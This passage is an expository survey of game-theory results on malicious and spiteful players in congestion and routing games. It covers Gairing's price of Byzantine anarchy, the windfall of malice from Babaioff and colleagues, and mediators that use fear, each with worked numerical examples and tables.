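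An example from Gairing shows that looking only at the worst equilibrium can give a one-sided picture. Three drivers share six roads, and the delay on each road equals the number of drivers on it. Each driver can take a short route, a long route or a tour of all six roads.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | g1, h1 | g2, h2, h3 |
| Driver 2 | g2, h2 | g3, h3, h1 |
| Driver 3 | g3, h3 | g1, h1, h2 |

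If all three take their short routes, each road carries one driver and each driver's delay is 2. No outcome is better, since every route has at least two roads.

If all three take their long routes, each g road carries one driver and each h road carries two, so each driver's delay is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. This is also an equilibrium. If driver 1 switched to her short route, she would join one driver on g1 and two on h1, so her delay would still be 2 + 3 = 5.

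Now suppose each driver is malicious with a small probability p. A malicious driver tours all six roads, which delays the others wherever they are. A selfish driver therefore expects 2p malicious drivers on every road. She also expects each of the other two to be driving selfishly with probability only 1 − p. If the other selfish drivers take their long routes, her expected delays are

- on the long route, 3(1 + 2p) + 2(1 − p) = 5 + 4p;
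- on the short route, 2(1 + 2p) + 3(1 − p) = 5 + p.

She switches to the short route. Gairing shows that the short route saves her at least 3p whatever the other selfish drivers do, so in the only equilibrium every selfish driver takes a short route, with an expected delay of 2(1 + 2p) = 2 + 4p.

| | No malice | p = 0.1 | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst equilibrium | 5 | 2.4 | 0.48 | −2.6 |
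| Best equilibrium | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | +0.4 |

The same malicious drivers cut delays by more than half if we compare the worst equilibria, but raise them by a fifth if we compare the best. Using a rate of change doesn't remove this disagreement. Delay in the best equilibrium rises at a relative rate of 2 per unit of p, while the worst equilibrium has no finite rate, because its delay drops from 5 to almost 2 as soon as p is above zero. This problem doesn't arise in the networks that Babaioff and colleagues study, because all equilibria without malice have the same delay there.

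The bad equilibrium in this example survives only because of a tie between 5 and 5, but the windfall does not depend on the tie. Suppose the delay on each g road is 1.1 times the number of drivers. Each of the three drivers on long routes then has a delay of 5.1 and would have 5.2 after switching, so the equilibrium is strict. With malice, the two delays become 5.1 + 4.2p and 5.2 + 1.1p, and the long routes remain an equilibrium until p reaches 1/31, about 0.032. Beyond that, only the short routes are an equilibrium.

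| p | Delay if all selfish drivers take short routes | Delay if all take long routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.10 | 5.10 |
| 0.02 | 2.18 | 5.18 |
| 0.05 | 2.31 | no longer an equilibrium |
| 0.10 | 2.52 | no longer an equilibrium |

Within each column, delay rises with malice. The worst case improves only because the bad equilibrium disappears, so drivers who were stuck on the long routes gain and drivers already on the short ones lose. A windfall can also occur when there is no worse equilibrium to remove. Babaioff and colleagues found one in a network that has only one equilibrium delay without malicious traffic and only one with it.

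In the original example, Gairing's windfall ratio is 5/(2 + 4p), which approaches 5/2 as p shrinks. He proves that the ratio can't exceed 5/2 in any game in his class, where delays are linear and all players are equally likely to be malicious. *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, by Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, shows that without malice the average delay in the worst equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the optimum. With malice, the selfish players' average delay can't fall below the optimum. A malicious driver could always take the route she would take if she were selfish. If all malicious drivers did so, the expected traffic would be the same as in an ordinary game, and the average delay would be no lower than the optimum. A malicious driver takes a different route only if it does more harm.

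### When the two sides are different games

Babaioff and colleagues object to the 2006 price of malice because it divides one worst-case ratio by another, and the two ratios may come from different games.

A class of two games is enough to show the problem. One is Gairing's game with equal delays on all roads. In the other, eleven drivers each have a private road, again with a delay equal to the number of drivers on it, and each can instead drive on all eleven roads. If all drivers are selfish, they stay on their own roads and each has a delay of 1. If each driver is malicious with probability 0.1, and malicious drivers use all the roads, a selfish driver expects one other driver on her road and a delay of 2.

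Malice multiplies the worst-case delay by 0.48 in Gairing's game and doubles it on the private roads. The price of malice for this class is 0.8, which would indicate a mild benefit but matches the change in neither game. It is the worst ratio to the optimum with malice, which is 2 and comes from the private roads, divided by the worst ratio without malice, which is 5/2 and comes from Gairing's game.

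The figure is still useful to a designer who doesn't know which game the users will face. Such a designer can guarantee a factor of 2 with these malicious drivers and only 2.5 without them. But these guarantees don't show what happens to a group when some of its members turn malicious. Milchtaich draws the same distinction in his 2021 paper on congestion games. In a price of anarchy for a whole family of games, the worst game may differ at each level of altruism or spite, so he keeps the game fixed and changes only the players' attitudes. He then either compares any two equilibria at different levels of spite or follows one equilibrium as the level gradually changes, as when reading down a column of the last table.

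The distinction matters for results about groups in which everyone is spiteful. Kleer and Schäfer (2017), in *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games*, study drivers who count each other driver on a road as only a fraction ρ of a driver. With delays that rise in a straight line, such a driver behaves as if she subtracted from her own delay 1 − ρ times the delay she causes others, so her spite rate is θ = 1 − ρ. For θ between 0 and about 3/8, their formulas become

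price of anarchy = (5 − 4θ)/(2 − θ), price of stability = (√3 + 1)/(√3 − θ).

As θ rises from 0 to about 3/8, the price of anarchy falls from 2.5 to about 2.15, the lowest value any ρ can achieve, while the price of stability rises from 1.58 to 2.01. Mild mutual spite thus improves the guarantee for the worst equilibrium but weakens the guarantee for the best one. Both measures are worst cases over all games of this type, so the fall to 2.15 doesn't imply that any particular group of drivers arrives sooner. A later paper, *Price of anarchy in congestion games with altruistic/spiteful players* (2020), adds an upper bound for more spiteful players, which completes the account of how the price of anarchy depends on spite.

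## How much damage can a malicious player do in a shared network?

A purely malicious player does little damage in a network whose routes run side by side, but a lot in a network where a single route crosses many others. These results come from two versions of the congestion game. In the non-atomic version, each driver is negligibly small, so a road can carry a fractional amount of traffic, such as 0.6 units. In the atomic version, a finite number of drivers each add one unit of traffic to every road they take.

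Babaioff and colleagues use the non-atomic version and let one malicious player split her share of the traffic among routes as she likes. She always sends all of it, because extra traffic never speeds anyone up.

### Which roads she loads

Suppose a road carries x units of selfish traffic and y units of malicious traffic, and its delay is ℓ(x + y). The selfish drivers on it lose x × ℓ(x + y) in total. A little more malicious traffic raises this loss at the rate

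x × ℓ′(x + y),

which is the number of victims times the steepness of the delay. Adding up these rates along a route gives the route a score, and in equilibrium the malicious player uses only routes with the highest score. For example, a road with 0.6 units of selfish traffic and a slope of 1 scores 0.6, while a road with 0.1 units and a slope of 3 scores 0.3. If she must choose between them, she takes the busy road, although the quiet one clogs more easily. If some route runs along both, it scores 0.9 and she takes that.

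If a malicious player controls little enough traffic, she uses only routes that already have the highest score in the equilibrium without malice. A network operator who knows the ordinary traffic and how steeply each delay rises can therefore identify the targets before an attack.

### Two roads and a chase

Babaioff and colleagues found no pure equilibrium in a game with only two roads between the same two places. The delay on each road is the square of its traffic, and the total traffic is two units. If everyone is selfish, one unit takes each road and the delay on each is 1.

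Now let a malicious player control one of the two units. Write a for the selfish traffic on road A and b for the malicious traffic there. The selfish drivers' total delay is

a(a + b)² + (1 − a)(2 − a − b)².

As a function of b, this curves upwards (its second derivative is 2), so it is largest at b = 0 or b = 1, and she does the most harm by putting all her traffic on one road. Suppose she picks A. The delay on A is then at least 1 even with no selfish traffic, and the delay on B is at most 1 even with all of it, so all the selfish drivers take B. She would then do more harm on B, but if she moves there, the selfish drivers move to A and she follows them again, so no pair of definite choices is stable.

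She can end the chase by tossing a fair coin to pick her road. The selfish drivers know the odds but not the result. On a road with x units of selfish traffic, the expected delay is

½x² + ½(x + 1)² = x² + x + ½.

The formula is the same for both roads, so the selfish drivers split evenly, and at x = ½ each expects a delay of 1.25. Neither road is then a better target, so the malicious player's coin toss is a best response. This is the only equilibrium, because if more than half the selfish drivers were on A, she would put all her traffic on A and drivers there would switch to B.

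So malice raises the average delay by 25%, although the total traffic hasn't changed. If the malicious player had split her unit evenly, each road would have carried one unit and the delay would have stayed at 1. With the coin toss, a driver meets half a unit of traffic half the time, for a delay of 0.25, and one and a half units the other half, for a delay of 2.25. The heavier traffic adds 1.25 to the delay, while the lighter traffic reduces it by only 0.75, because the delay curve is convex (it gets steeper as traffic grows). With other delay curves and the selfish traffic still evenly split, the comparison between the coin toss and the even split has a different result.

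| Delay on each road | She splits her traffic evenly | She tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| √x | 1 | 0.97 |
| x | 1 | 1 |
| x² | 1 | 1.25 |

Babaioff and colleagues prove more generally that a pure equilibrium always exists if every delay is a weakly concave function of traffic, meaning that its slope never increases as traffic grows, as with a straight line. For any continuous delay functions, an equilibrium exists in which only the malicious player randomises.

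The proof uses the fact that ordinary congestion games have a potential, a number that falls whenever a driver switches to a faster route, so an outcome that minimises it is an equilibrium. The selfish drivers together therefore act like one player who minimises the potential, and the game reduces to two players. When delays are concave, the malicious player's payoff is concave in how she divides her traffic, and a standard fixed-point theorem gives a pure equilibrium. When delays are not concave, the malicious player may need to randomise. But if delays strictly increase with traffic, the selfish side never does, because the potential is strictly convex in the selfish traffic and replacing a lottery over traffic patterns with its average always lowers the expected potential. Adding a tiny slope and letting it shrink to zero extends the result to delays with flat stretches.

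The coin toss works only because one person controls all the malicious traffic. Karakostas and Viglas (2003) had earlier studied many tiny malicious users who don't coordinate. In the two-road example, each of them could toss her own coin, but the tosses would average out to half of the malicious traffic on each road, and the delay would be 1. So the uncoordinated users do no harm here, while a coordinated player adds 25% to the delay. Babaioff and colleagues show that the two models agree whenever delays are concave. Karakostas and Viglas compared how the good users fare when they choose routes selfishly with how they fare when one planner routes them, with the malicious traffic present in both cases. They left open how equilibria with and without malice compare.

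### Roads that run side by side

The two-road example used both a convex delay and a coin toss, and on parallel roads a malicious player can't slow the selfish drivers without a convex delay and some randomization. Let L be the delay when all the traffic is selfish, and suppose a malicious player takes over some of it and divides it between the roads in any fixed way. If the selfish drivers' delay then rose above L, every road would have a delay above L, since they take the fastest road. Every road that was originally in use would then carry more traffic, which is impossible because the total hasn't changed. So the selfish drivers' delay is at most L. When delays are concave, randomizing doesn't help her either, because the expected delay is no higher than if she sent the same average traffic without randomizing.

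A malicious player can still hurt traffic that was doing better than L. Chakrabarty and colleagues study a game in which a planner routes the non-malicious share, 1 − α, along parallel roads whose delays are straight-line functions of their traffic. The game has a pure equilibrium. One of the malicious player's best strategies is to route her share as selfish drivers would if they had the network to themselves, so she can do no more harm than selfish drivers would.

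One unit of traffic can use two roads, one with a constant delay of 1 and one whose delay equals its traffic. If everyone is selfish, all the traffic takes the second road and the delay is 1. A planner in charge of all the traffic sends half along each road, for an average delay of (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. If a malicious player controls a tenth of the traffic, she sends it along the second road, because she can't slow the first. The planner divides the remaining 0.9 evenly. The second road then carries 0.55, and the planner's average delay is (1 + 0.55)/2 = 0.775, which is 3.3% higher than without the malicious player. In this network, a malicious share α raises the planner's average delay by a fraction α/3. If selfish drivers replaced the planner, their delay would be 1 with or without the malicious traffic.

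Chakrabarty and colleagues prove that on any set of parallel roads with straight-line delays, malice raises the planner's average delay by a factor of at most 1 + α/2. For the proof, the planner simply takes the best allocation for all the traffic and scales it down to her share. The malicious player's best reply is to put everything on the road where the planner's traffic times the slope is largest. If OPT is the lowest possible cost for all the traffic, the planner's cost is then

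(1 − α)² × OPT + α(1 − α) × K.

Here K combines the traffic-related part of the optimal delay on the attacked road with the average of the fixed delays on all the roads. The conditions for an optimum imply that K is at most 1.5 × OPT. Dividing by the planner's share of the optimum, (1 − α) × OPT, gives a bound of (1 − α) + 1.5α = 1 + α/2. When α is above 2/3, a bound of 4/3 is tighter. It holds because the planner can keep her average delay to at most L, for the reason given above, and Roughgarden and Tardos had shown that L is at most 4/3 of the optimum when each road's delay is a straight-line function of its traffic.

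A pure equilibrium also always exists when the roads form a general network with straight-line delays. The planner's cost is convex in her own allocation and linear in her opponent's, and the fixed-point theorem that Babaioff and colleagues use requires only these two conditions. The paper leaves this question open, and Chakrabarty and colleagues suspected that a pure equilibrium does not always exist, though they had no example.

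### One route that crosses all the others

Parallel roads no longer protect the other players when the malicious player has a route that selfish drivers would never take. Babaioff and colleagues build such a network from m parallel roads, all with the same delay function ℓ, and add a one-way, zero-delay link from the end of each road to the start of the next. A selfish driver takes one road and ignores the links, since following one would only add the delay of another road. The malicious player uses the links to send her traffic through all m roads, one after another.

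Without malice, each road carries X units, so there are mX units in all. If a malicious player controls a share ε of the traffic, each road carries (1 − ε)X units of selfish traffic and all of her εmX units:

(1 − ε)X + εmX = X × [1 + ε(m − 1)].

Each malicious driver takes the place of a selfish one who would have used one road, and uses m, so the network carries m − 1 extra journeys for each of them. The effect on delay depends on the relative slope d, the largest value of x × ℓ′(x)/ℓ(x). It gives the percentage rise in delay for each 1% rise in traffic, where that rise is steepest. For ℓ(x) = x it is 1, for x² it is 2, and for x⁴ it is 4. Choosing X at the steepest point gives a price of malice, in the sense of a rate of change, of

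d(m − 1).

With five roads and delays equal to traffic, the price of malice is 4, so 1% of malicious traffic makes everyone else's journey 4% longer. The damage is greater when delays rise more steeply with traffic or when there are more roads.

| Roads | Delay function | Extra delay from 1% malicious traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 4% |
| 5 | x² | 8.2% |
| 5 | x⁴ | 17% |
| 50 | x | 49% |

Having a planner route the other players gives no better protection. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that adding one such route to their parallel roads makes the harm grow in proportion to the number of roads, even though the delay on every road is still a linear function of its traffic.

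These networks contain no loops. If traffic could circle, the malicious player could keep circling to create as much traffic as she liked, and the game would have no equilibrium. Even without loops, d(m − 1) shows only how bad things can get in one family of networks. Babaioff and colleagues leave open how large the price of malice can be for a given relative slope and longest route. They also leave open which networks suffer from malice and which benefit, as a few do.

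### A finite number of drivers

The games that Gairing studies, with an expected number Δ of malicious drivers, are atomic. His price of Byzantine anarchy, PoB(Δ), compares the worst equilibrium with the malice-free optimum. For straight-line delays and drivers who are all equally likely to be malicious, he proves that

Δ + 2 < PoB(Δ) ≤ Δ + (3 + √(5 + 4Δ))/2.

The lower bound comes from extending his three-driver game, where malice removed a bad equilibrium, to n drivers in a ring. Each driver again has a short route (one g road and one h road), a long route (one g road and two h roads) and the tour of every road. The delay on an h road is still the number of drivers on it, but the delay on a g road now rises faster with traffic. The bad equilibrium therefore survives, because a driver who switched to the short route would join another selfish driver on a g road.

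Suppose there are very many drivers, five of whom are malicious on average, and the delay on a g road is 6 times the number of drivers. Without malice, the best outcome is for everyone to take the short route, with a delay of 6 + 1 = 7. With malice, every road carries five extra drivers on average. If all the selfish drivers take their long routes, each has

- one g road with 1 selfish and 5 malicious drivers, for a delay of 6 × 6 = 36;
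- two h roads with 2 selfish and 5 malicious drivers each, for a delay of 7 + 7 = 14.

The total is 50. A driver who switched to her short route would have a delay of 6 × 7 = 42 on the g road and 8 on the h road, which is also 50, so nobody gains by switching. A slightly steeper g road would make switching strictly worse. The ratio to the optimum is 50/7, or about 7.1.

Most of this is the direct effect of the extra traffic. If all the selfish drivers took their short routes, their delay would still be 36 + 6 = 42, six times the optimum. The remaining factor of 50/42, about 1.2, arises because the drivers are in a worse equilibrium. For general Δ, the same construction, with delay rising 1 + Δ times as steeply on g roads as on h roads, gives a ratio of Δ + 2 + 1/(Δ + 2), slightly more than the bound Gairing states. At Δ = 0 this is 5/2, the known price of anarchy without malice.

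To prove the upper bound, Gairing starts with a selfish driver in equilibrium who considers switching to the route she would take in the best outcome without malice. She can't gain by it. On any road, the malicious drivers add at most Δ to the expected traffic, even if they all tour the whole network. This puts a ceiling on her delay after the switch, and therefore on her delay in equilibrium. Adding up these ceilings over all drivers produces terms of the form xy, the traffic on a road in equilibrium times the traffic there in the optimum. For any c > 0,

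xy ≤ cx² + y²/(4c).

The x² terms add up to at most c times the equilibrium cost, and the y² terms to at most 1/(4c) times the optimal cost. Moving the equilibrium cost to one side leaves

PoB(Δ) ≤ (Δ + 1 + 1/(4c))/(1 − c),

and the best choice of c gives Gairing's formula. At Δ = 1, for example, the best c is 1/4, and the bound is 3 ÷ (3/4) = 4.

| Expected malicious drivers (Δ) | PoB is at least | PoB is at most |
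|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.62 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 7.14 | 9.00 |
| 10 | 12.08 | 14.85 |

Gairing's price of malice is PoB(Δ) divided by 5/2. By this measure, ten malicious drivers multiply the worst-case ratio by between 4.8 and 5.9. He conjectures that PoB(Δ) stays within a constant of Δ. If drivers differ in how likely they are to be malicious, his upper bound is multiplied by n(1 − p)/(n − Δ), where p is the smallest of their probabilities. With 100 drivers, ten of them certain to be malicious and the others certain not to be, this factor is 100/90.

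The bounds depend on the number of malicious drivers, not their share of the traffic. In the ring, five malicious drivers multiply delays about sevenfold even if there are a million drivers, because each of the five drives on every road while each road carries only one or two selfish drivers. If the best outcome had 100 drivers on every road, the five would add only 5% to the traffic. Gairing's bounds, like d(m − 1), describe networks in which the malicious traffic can be on every road at once.

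### When play may never settle

Straight-line delays guarantee a pure equilibrium in the non-atomic version, but not when traffic consists of whole drivers, even if each driver uses just one road. Gairing gives an exact rule for the simplest case, in which n drivers choose among r identical roads and each is malicious with the same probability p. A pure equilibrium exists only if p is at most ½ and either there are two roads or r divides n.

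With nine drivers and three roads, the selfish drivers can split three to a road. With ten drivers, one road has to take four. Without malice this would be stable, since a driver who moved from the road with four to one with three would again be one of four. But if drivers may be malicious, the malicious ones target the crowded road, so one of the four does better by leaving. Another road then becomes the crowded one.

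Gairing proves that when roads differ and each driver has her own list of roads to choose from, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, even if only one driver has any chance of being malicious. A method that was fast on every case would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

Gairing's proof builds the chase from the two-road example into a larger game. Driver 1, who may be malicious, and driver 2 can both use the same three roads. If driver 2 settles on one of them, the malicious version of driver 1 goes there too, and driver 2 moves to whichever one is empty. Driver 2 can escape only to a fourth road, and she stays there only if no one else uses it. Other drivers can also use the fourth road, and they stay off it only if they can all find places elsewhere. Gairing arranges their roads so that this is possible exactly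 when a given logical formula can be made true. Deciding whether play can settle is therefore as hard as deciding whether the formula can be made true.

### When everyone is a little spiteful

In *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* (2008), Chen and Kempe study populations of drivers with finite spite rates in the non-atomic version of the game, where each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. They prove that an equilibrium exists even if the population contains infinitely many types, each with its own degree of altruism or spite. No single driver is large enough to set off the endless rerouting that one large malicious player can cause.

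If everyone has the same spite rate θ and delays are straight lines, their bound on the price of anarchy becomes

4/[(1 − θ)(3 + θ)].

This is 4/3 for selfish drivers, 1.64 at θ = 1/4 and 2.29 at θ = 1/2, and it grows without limit as θ approaches 1.

Two parallel roads are enough to reach the bound. Suppose one road has a constant delay of 1/2, the other has a delay equal to its traffic, there is one unit of traffic, and everyone has a spite rate of 1/2. If everyone is on the second road, the delay is 1. A driver who moved to the first road would cut her own delay by 1/2. By staying, she adds a total delay of 1 for the others per unit of traffic she represents. The damage ratio of staying is therefore 2, exactly the level at which a spite rate of 1/2 makes it worthwhile, so everyone stays even though the first road is twice as fast. The best outcome sends a quarter of the traffic along the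 second road and has an average delay of 0.4375, so the equilibrium delay is 1/0.4375, or about 2.29, times the best possible.

On the same two roads, a few purely malicious drivers among selfish ones would do no harm, because the selfish drivers would switch to the road with constant travel time whenever the other became slower. The malicious drivers can do harm if the drivers who would have to switch are spiteful too.

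Milchtaich gives a similar bound for a finite number of users who can each split their traffic between routes. With straight-line delays and a shared spite rate θ, the price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 − θ) + 1/2, which is 1.5 for selfish users and 2.5 at θ = 1/2. The losses are much smaller in his worked example, where three users each ship one unit along a short path, a longer path, or a mixture of both. The total cost is 9 at best, 9.69 with selfish users, and 11.45 with users who have a spite rate of 1.

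## Can a malicious player leave the others better off?

A malicious player can leave the others better off if there are at least two of them and they are already harming each other. A purely malicious player holds a single victim to his security value, so the victim can't gain from her presence. But members of a group often hurt one another without malice, and the threat of harm from a malicious player can make them stop. Babaioff and colleagues sketch this with a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which players can also "inspect". They don't specify the payoffs, but the example can be worked through with simple numbers.

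### The inspector

Ruth, Carl and Dan each choose to contribute, do nothing or inspect. A player who contributes loses 3 and gives 2 to each of the three players, including the contributor. A player who inspects loses 1 and lowers the payoff of every other player who did not contribute by 2.

If all three players are selfish, nobody inspects, because inspecting always earns 1 less than doing nothing. Without inspections, contributing also earns 1 less than doing nothing, so nobody contributes. In the only equilibrium, everyone therefore gets 0, although each would get 3 if all contributed.

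Now give Ruth a spite rate θ. Carl and Dan still never inspect. If Ruth inspects with probability q, contributing costs Carl a net 1 and saves him 2q on average, so he contributes if q is above 1/2 and does nothing if it is below. Dan reasons the same way. Ruth never contributes, since that would cost her money and help the others. Inspecting costs her 1 and takes 2 from each non-contributor, so it pays her when

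2θ × (expected number of non-contributors) > 1.

There are at most two non-contributors, so below θ = 1/4 nothing changes. Above 1/4, Ruth can't settle on a definite choice. If she always inspected, Carl and Dan would both contribute, and she would have no reason to pay for inspections. If she never did, neither would contribute, and she would start. The same chase rules out every probability except q = 1/2, where Carl and Dan are indifferent. Ruth must be indifferent too, so the expected number of non-contributors is 1/(2θ), and the expected number of contributors is

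K = 2 − 1/(2θ).

Because Carl is indifferent, his payoff is the same as if he did nothing: 2 times the probability that Dan contributes, minus the 1 he loses on average to inspections. Adding the same expression for Dan gives them a joint payoff of

2K − 2 = 2 − 1/θ.

Ruth receives 2 from each contribution and pays for an inspection half the time, so she earns 2K − 1/2 = 7/2 − 1/θ.

| θ | Expected contributors | Carl and Dan together | Ruth |
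|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| just above 1/4 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.67 | 3.17 |
| no limit | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |

Mild spite has no effect, moderate spite hurts the other players, and strong spite helps them. A moderately spiteful Ruth will pay for an inspection only if she thinks Carl and Dan are likely not to contribute, so in equilibrium they must often not contribute. When θ is just above 1/4, they almost never contribute, and each loses 1 on average. Neither can do worse than this in equilibrium, because he could guarantee himself −1 by contributing. A very spiteful Ruth will inspect even for a slim chance of catching someone, so Carl and Dan can contribute almost all the time. When θ is above 1/2, all three players earn more than they would if Ruth were selfish.

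Without Dan, the same threat would only hurt Carl. Ruth would inspect half the time once θ passed 1/2, and Carl would get −1 instead of 0, whether he contributed or not. The threat lowers each victim's payoff by 1 on average, and only the 2 he gets from another victim's contribution can make up for that loss.

### What the threat depends on

Inspection helps because it harms the players who don't contribute. Suppose it also destroys an amount w of each contributor's payoff, and that Ruth is purely malicious and so always inspects. If w is below 1, Carl and Dan contribute and each earns 1 − w. If w is above 1, contributing no longer spares them enough harm to be worthwhile, so they stop and each loses 2. As w rises and the harm becomes less selective, their joint gain shrinks steadily to zero, then becomes a loss of 4 once w passes 1.

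The gain also depends on Ruth taking the others' behaviour as given, as every player does in a Nash equilibrium. If she could announce a plan and stick to it, she would do far more harm. Inspecting 49% of the time would make contributing not quite worthwhile, and Carl and Dan would each lose 0.98. Even promising never to inspect would keep their payoffs at 0. Ruth prefers that promise to the equilibrium when θ is above 2, because inspections then lead to contributions she doesn't want.

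In general, a malicious player who can commit to a strategy can always copy what a selfish player in her place would have done. The others can then do no better than their old equilibrium or another that was already open to them. This is why Babaioff and colleagues describe their malicious player as "myopic". She picks the most harmful action against the traffic she sees and ignores how that traffic will respond.

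### A road network where malice saves time

Babaioff and colleagues' windfall of malice is the same effect in a road network. One unit of traffic travels from S to T, and delays depend on traffic raised to the power d.

| Road | Delay with traffic x |
|---|---|
| S→U and W→T | x^d/2 |
| U→M and N→W | (2x)^d/2 |
| S→W and U→T | 1 |
| U→N, M→W and M→N | 0 |

Drivers can take two side routes, S→W→T and S→U→T, or two middle routes, S→U→M→W→T and S→U→N→W→T. Without malice, all the drivers take the middle routes, half on each. They spend 1/2 on S→U, 1/2 on the slow road in the middle and 1/2 on W→T, for a total of 3/2. A side route would also take 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, so nobody gains by switching.

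Now a malicious player takes over a share ε of the traffic and sends it along S→U→M→N→W→T, using the zero-delay link from M to N to cross both slow middle roads. This route includes every road whose delay depends on traffic, so no other route does more harm, whatever the selfish drivers do.

Let y be the total traffic on S→U, selfish and malicious together. By symmetry, W→T carries y as well. Some selfish drivers now move to the side routes, and all routes in use must take equally long. Comparing the middle section with the side road S→W, which has a delay of 1, gives

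(delay on S→U) + (delay on one slow middle road) = 1.

The selfish traffic adds up to 1 − ε. Counting it at S and at U shows that each slow middle road carries y − 1/2 + ε/2, including the malicious traffic. The condition becomes

y^d + (2y − 1 + ε)^d = 2.

At ε = 0 the solution is y = 1. Differentiating there gives dy′ + d(2y′ + 1) = 0, so y′ = −1/3. Each 1% of traffic that turns malicious therefore lowers the load on the two shared roads by a third of 1%. A selfish driver's delay is 1 + y^d/2, and its derivative with respect to ε is −d/6 at ε = 0. Dividing by the original delay of 3/2 gives a price of malice of −d/9.

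With linear delays and 10% malicious traffic, y is 0.967 and the delay is 1.483 instead of 1.5. The malicious traffic slows the middle road, so some drivers avoid it. Those who take S→W stay off S→U, and those who take U→T stay off W→T. The drivers who still use the middle road lose time there but save slightly more on S→U and W→T.

The delay falls only because malicious drivers replace selfish ones. If up to half a unit of malicious traffic is instead added to a full unit of selfish traffic, the same equations give y = 1 and the delay stays at 3/2.

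| Traffic, with linear delays | Selfish drivers' delay |
|---|---|
| 1 selfish | 1.5 |
| 0.9 selfish, 0.1 malicious | 1.483 |
| 0.9 selfish | 1.35 |
| 1 selfish, 0.1 malicious | 1.5 |

So a road operator should ban the malicious tenth of the traffic if it can, but should leave those drivers alone if it can only make them selfish. In the inspection game, by contrast, Carl and Dan gain from a purely malicious Ruth whether she replaces a selfish player or joins the two of them from outside, since they would earn 0 on their own.

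There is also no saving if every driver is a little spiteful. In this network with linear delays, everyone stays on the middle routes and the delay stays at 1.5 if all drivers share a spite rate below 1. Milchtaich proves that shared spite never raises the total payoff in games with a continuum of drivers, whatever the shape of the delays.

### Braess's paradox and the missing bound

In Braess's paradox, adding a road to a network makes every driver's journey longer. The network above already contains such a road, the middle section. With linear delays, closing it would send half the drivers along each side route and cut the journey from 1.5 to 1.25. The malicious player has a similar but smaller effect when she clogs the middle section. At best, when she controls 60% of the traffic, the delay falls to 1.4.

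In the standard Braess network, a malicious driver doesn't help the others. All the selfish drivers already take the one route through both congested roads, and a malicious driver takes the same route as the selfish driver she replaced. To get an example where malice helps, Babaioff and colleagues had to split the middle section in two. A selfish driver then uses one slow middle road, while a malicious driver uses two, and that extra use pushes the others away.

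Babaioff and colleagues compare the sizes of the two effects. Roughgarden had shown that the harm from Braess's paradox, measured as a ratio of delays, has a limit that depends only on the size of the network. The price of malice, −d/9, has no such limit, because d can be arbitrarily large in a network of fixed size. Whatever d is, y falls by the same third of a percent, but where the delay on a road depends on a high power of traffic, it reacts d times as strongly.

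This comparison sets a rate against a ratio, however. The selfish drivers' delay in this network is 1 + y^d/2, so it can't fall below 1, and no amount of malice can cut it by more than a third. Solving the equation for y gives the actual savings:

| d | Saving with 1% malicious traffic | Saving with 10% malicious traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.44% | 4.4% |
| 20 | 2.2% | 18% |
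| 100 | 10% | 33% |

If delay rises steeply enough with traffic, an arbitrarily small amount of malicious traffic can bring the saving close to one third. But road delays don't rise with the hundredth power of traffic, and with a fourth power, 1% malicious traffic saves each driver less than half a percent.

### Can a group get the gain without the malicious player?

If fear of harm improves behaviour, someone well-meaning might be able to supply it. In *Fear in Mediation*, Díaz, Mitsche and colleagues try this with a mediator, a trusted outsider who privately recommends an action to each player. The players know how the mediator chooses its recommendations and are free to ignore them. The mediator usually recommends a good plan and occasionally a frightening one, without telling anyone which it picked.

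The mediator is first applied to the anti-virus game of Moscibroda and colleagues, in which malicious players can frighten selfish ones into protecting themselves. The game has n computers in a square grid, and protecting one costs 1. A virus starts at a random computer and spreads between unprotected neighbours, and each infection costs L. The total cost in equilibrium is of order n, but the mediator reduces it to order n^(2/3) × L^(1/3), which is the best possible order.

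With a million computers and L = 1000, every unprotected cluster in equilibrium has 1000 computers, so an unprotected owner has a 1 in 1000 chance of losing 1000. Every owner's expected cost is 1, so the total is 1,000,000. A good plan protects every tenth row and column, which costs about 190,000. This leaves blocks of 81 unprotected computers, and their expected infections add about 66,000. The plan isn't an equilibrium, because an owner who is supposed to protect would rather take the small risk of infection.

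In the frightening plan, only half the owners protect, and the rest form one huge cluster in which each has about an even chance of infection. If the mediator picks this plan 0.065% of the time, an owner told to protect puts its chance higher, at about 0.17%, because the plan has more protected computers. At that chance, ignoring the advice would cost him slightly more than 1 on average, so he protects. Owners told not to protect are also willing to follow the advice. The frightening plan is very costly when it happens, but the total expected cost is about 418,000, well under half the equilibrium cost.

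Their other success does not depend on malice, even as inspiration. In a version of the El Farol game, people choose between staying at home, at a cost of 1/2, and going to a bar, at a cost of |1 − 2x| when a share x of them go. Going costs nothing if the bar is half full and 1 if it is empty or packed. In equilibrium everyone's cost is 1/2. If half went, the average cost would be 1/4, but this is not an equilibrium because those at home would do better by going too.

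The mediator tells everyone to stay at home with probability 1/3, and otherwise sends half to the bar. Anyone sent to the bar knows it will be half full, and goes. Anyone told to stay at home thinks the bar is equally likely to be empty or half full. Going would cost him 1/2 on average, the same as staying, so he gains nothing by going. The average cost falls to 1/3, which Díaz and colleagues prove is the best any mediator can do. They note that this game has no windfall of malice, so a mediator can help players in a game where malicious players do not.

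The reverse also happens. Díaz and colleagues prove that no mediator improves on the best ordinary equilibrium in a class of congestion games, in which they include the network of Babaioff and colleagues. Their theorem requires that a route never be slower when fewer drivers take it, wherever the other drivers go. Taken literally, this condition excludes networks whose routes share roads, as they do in that network. But the conclusion still holds there if the argument is applied to roads instead of routes.

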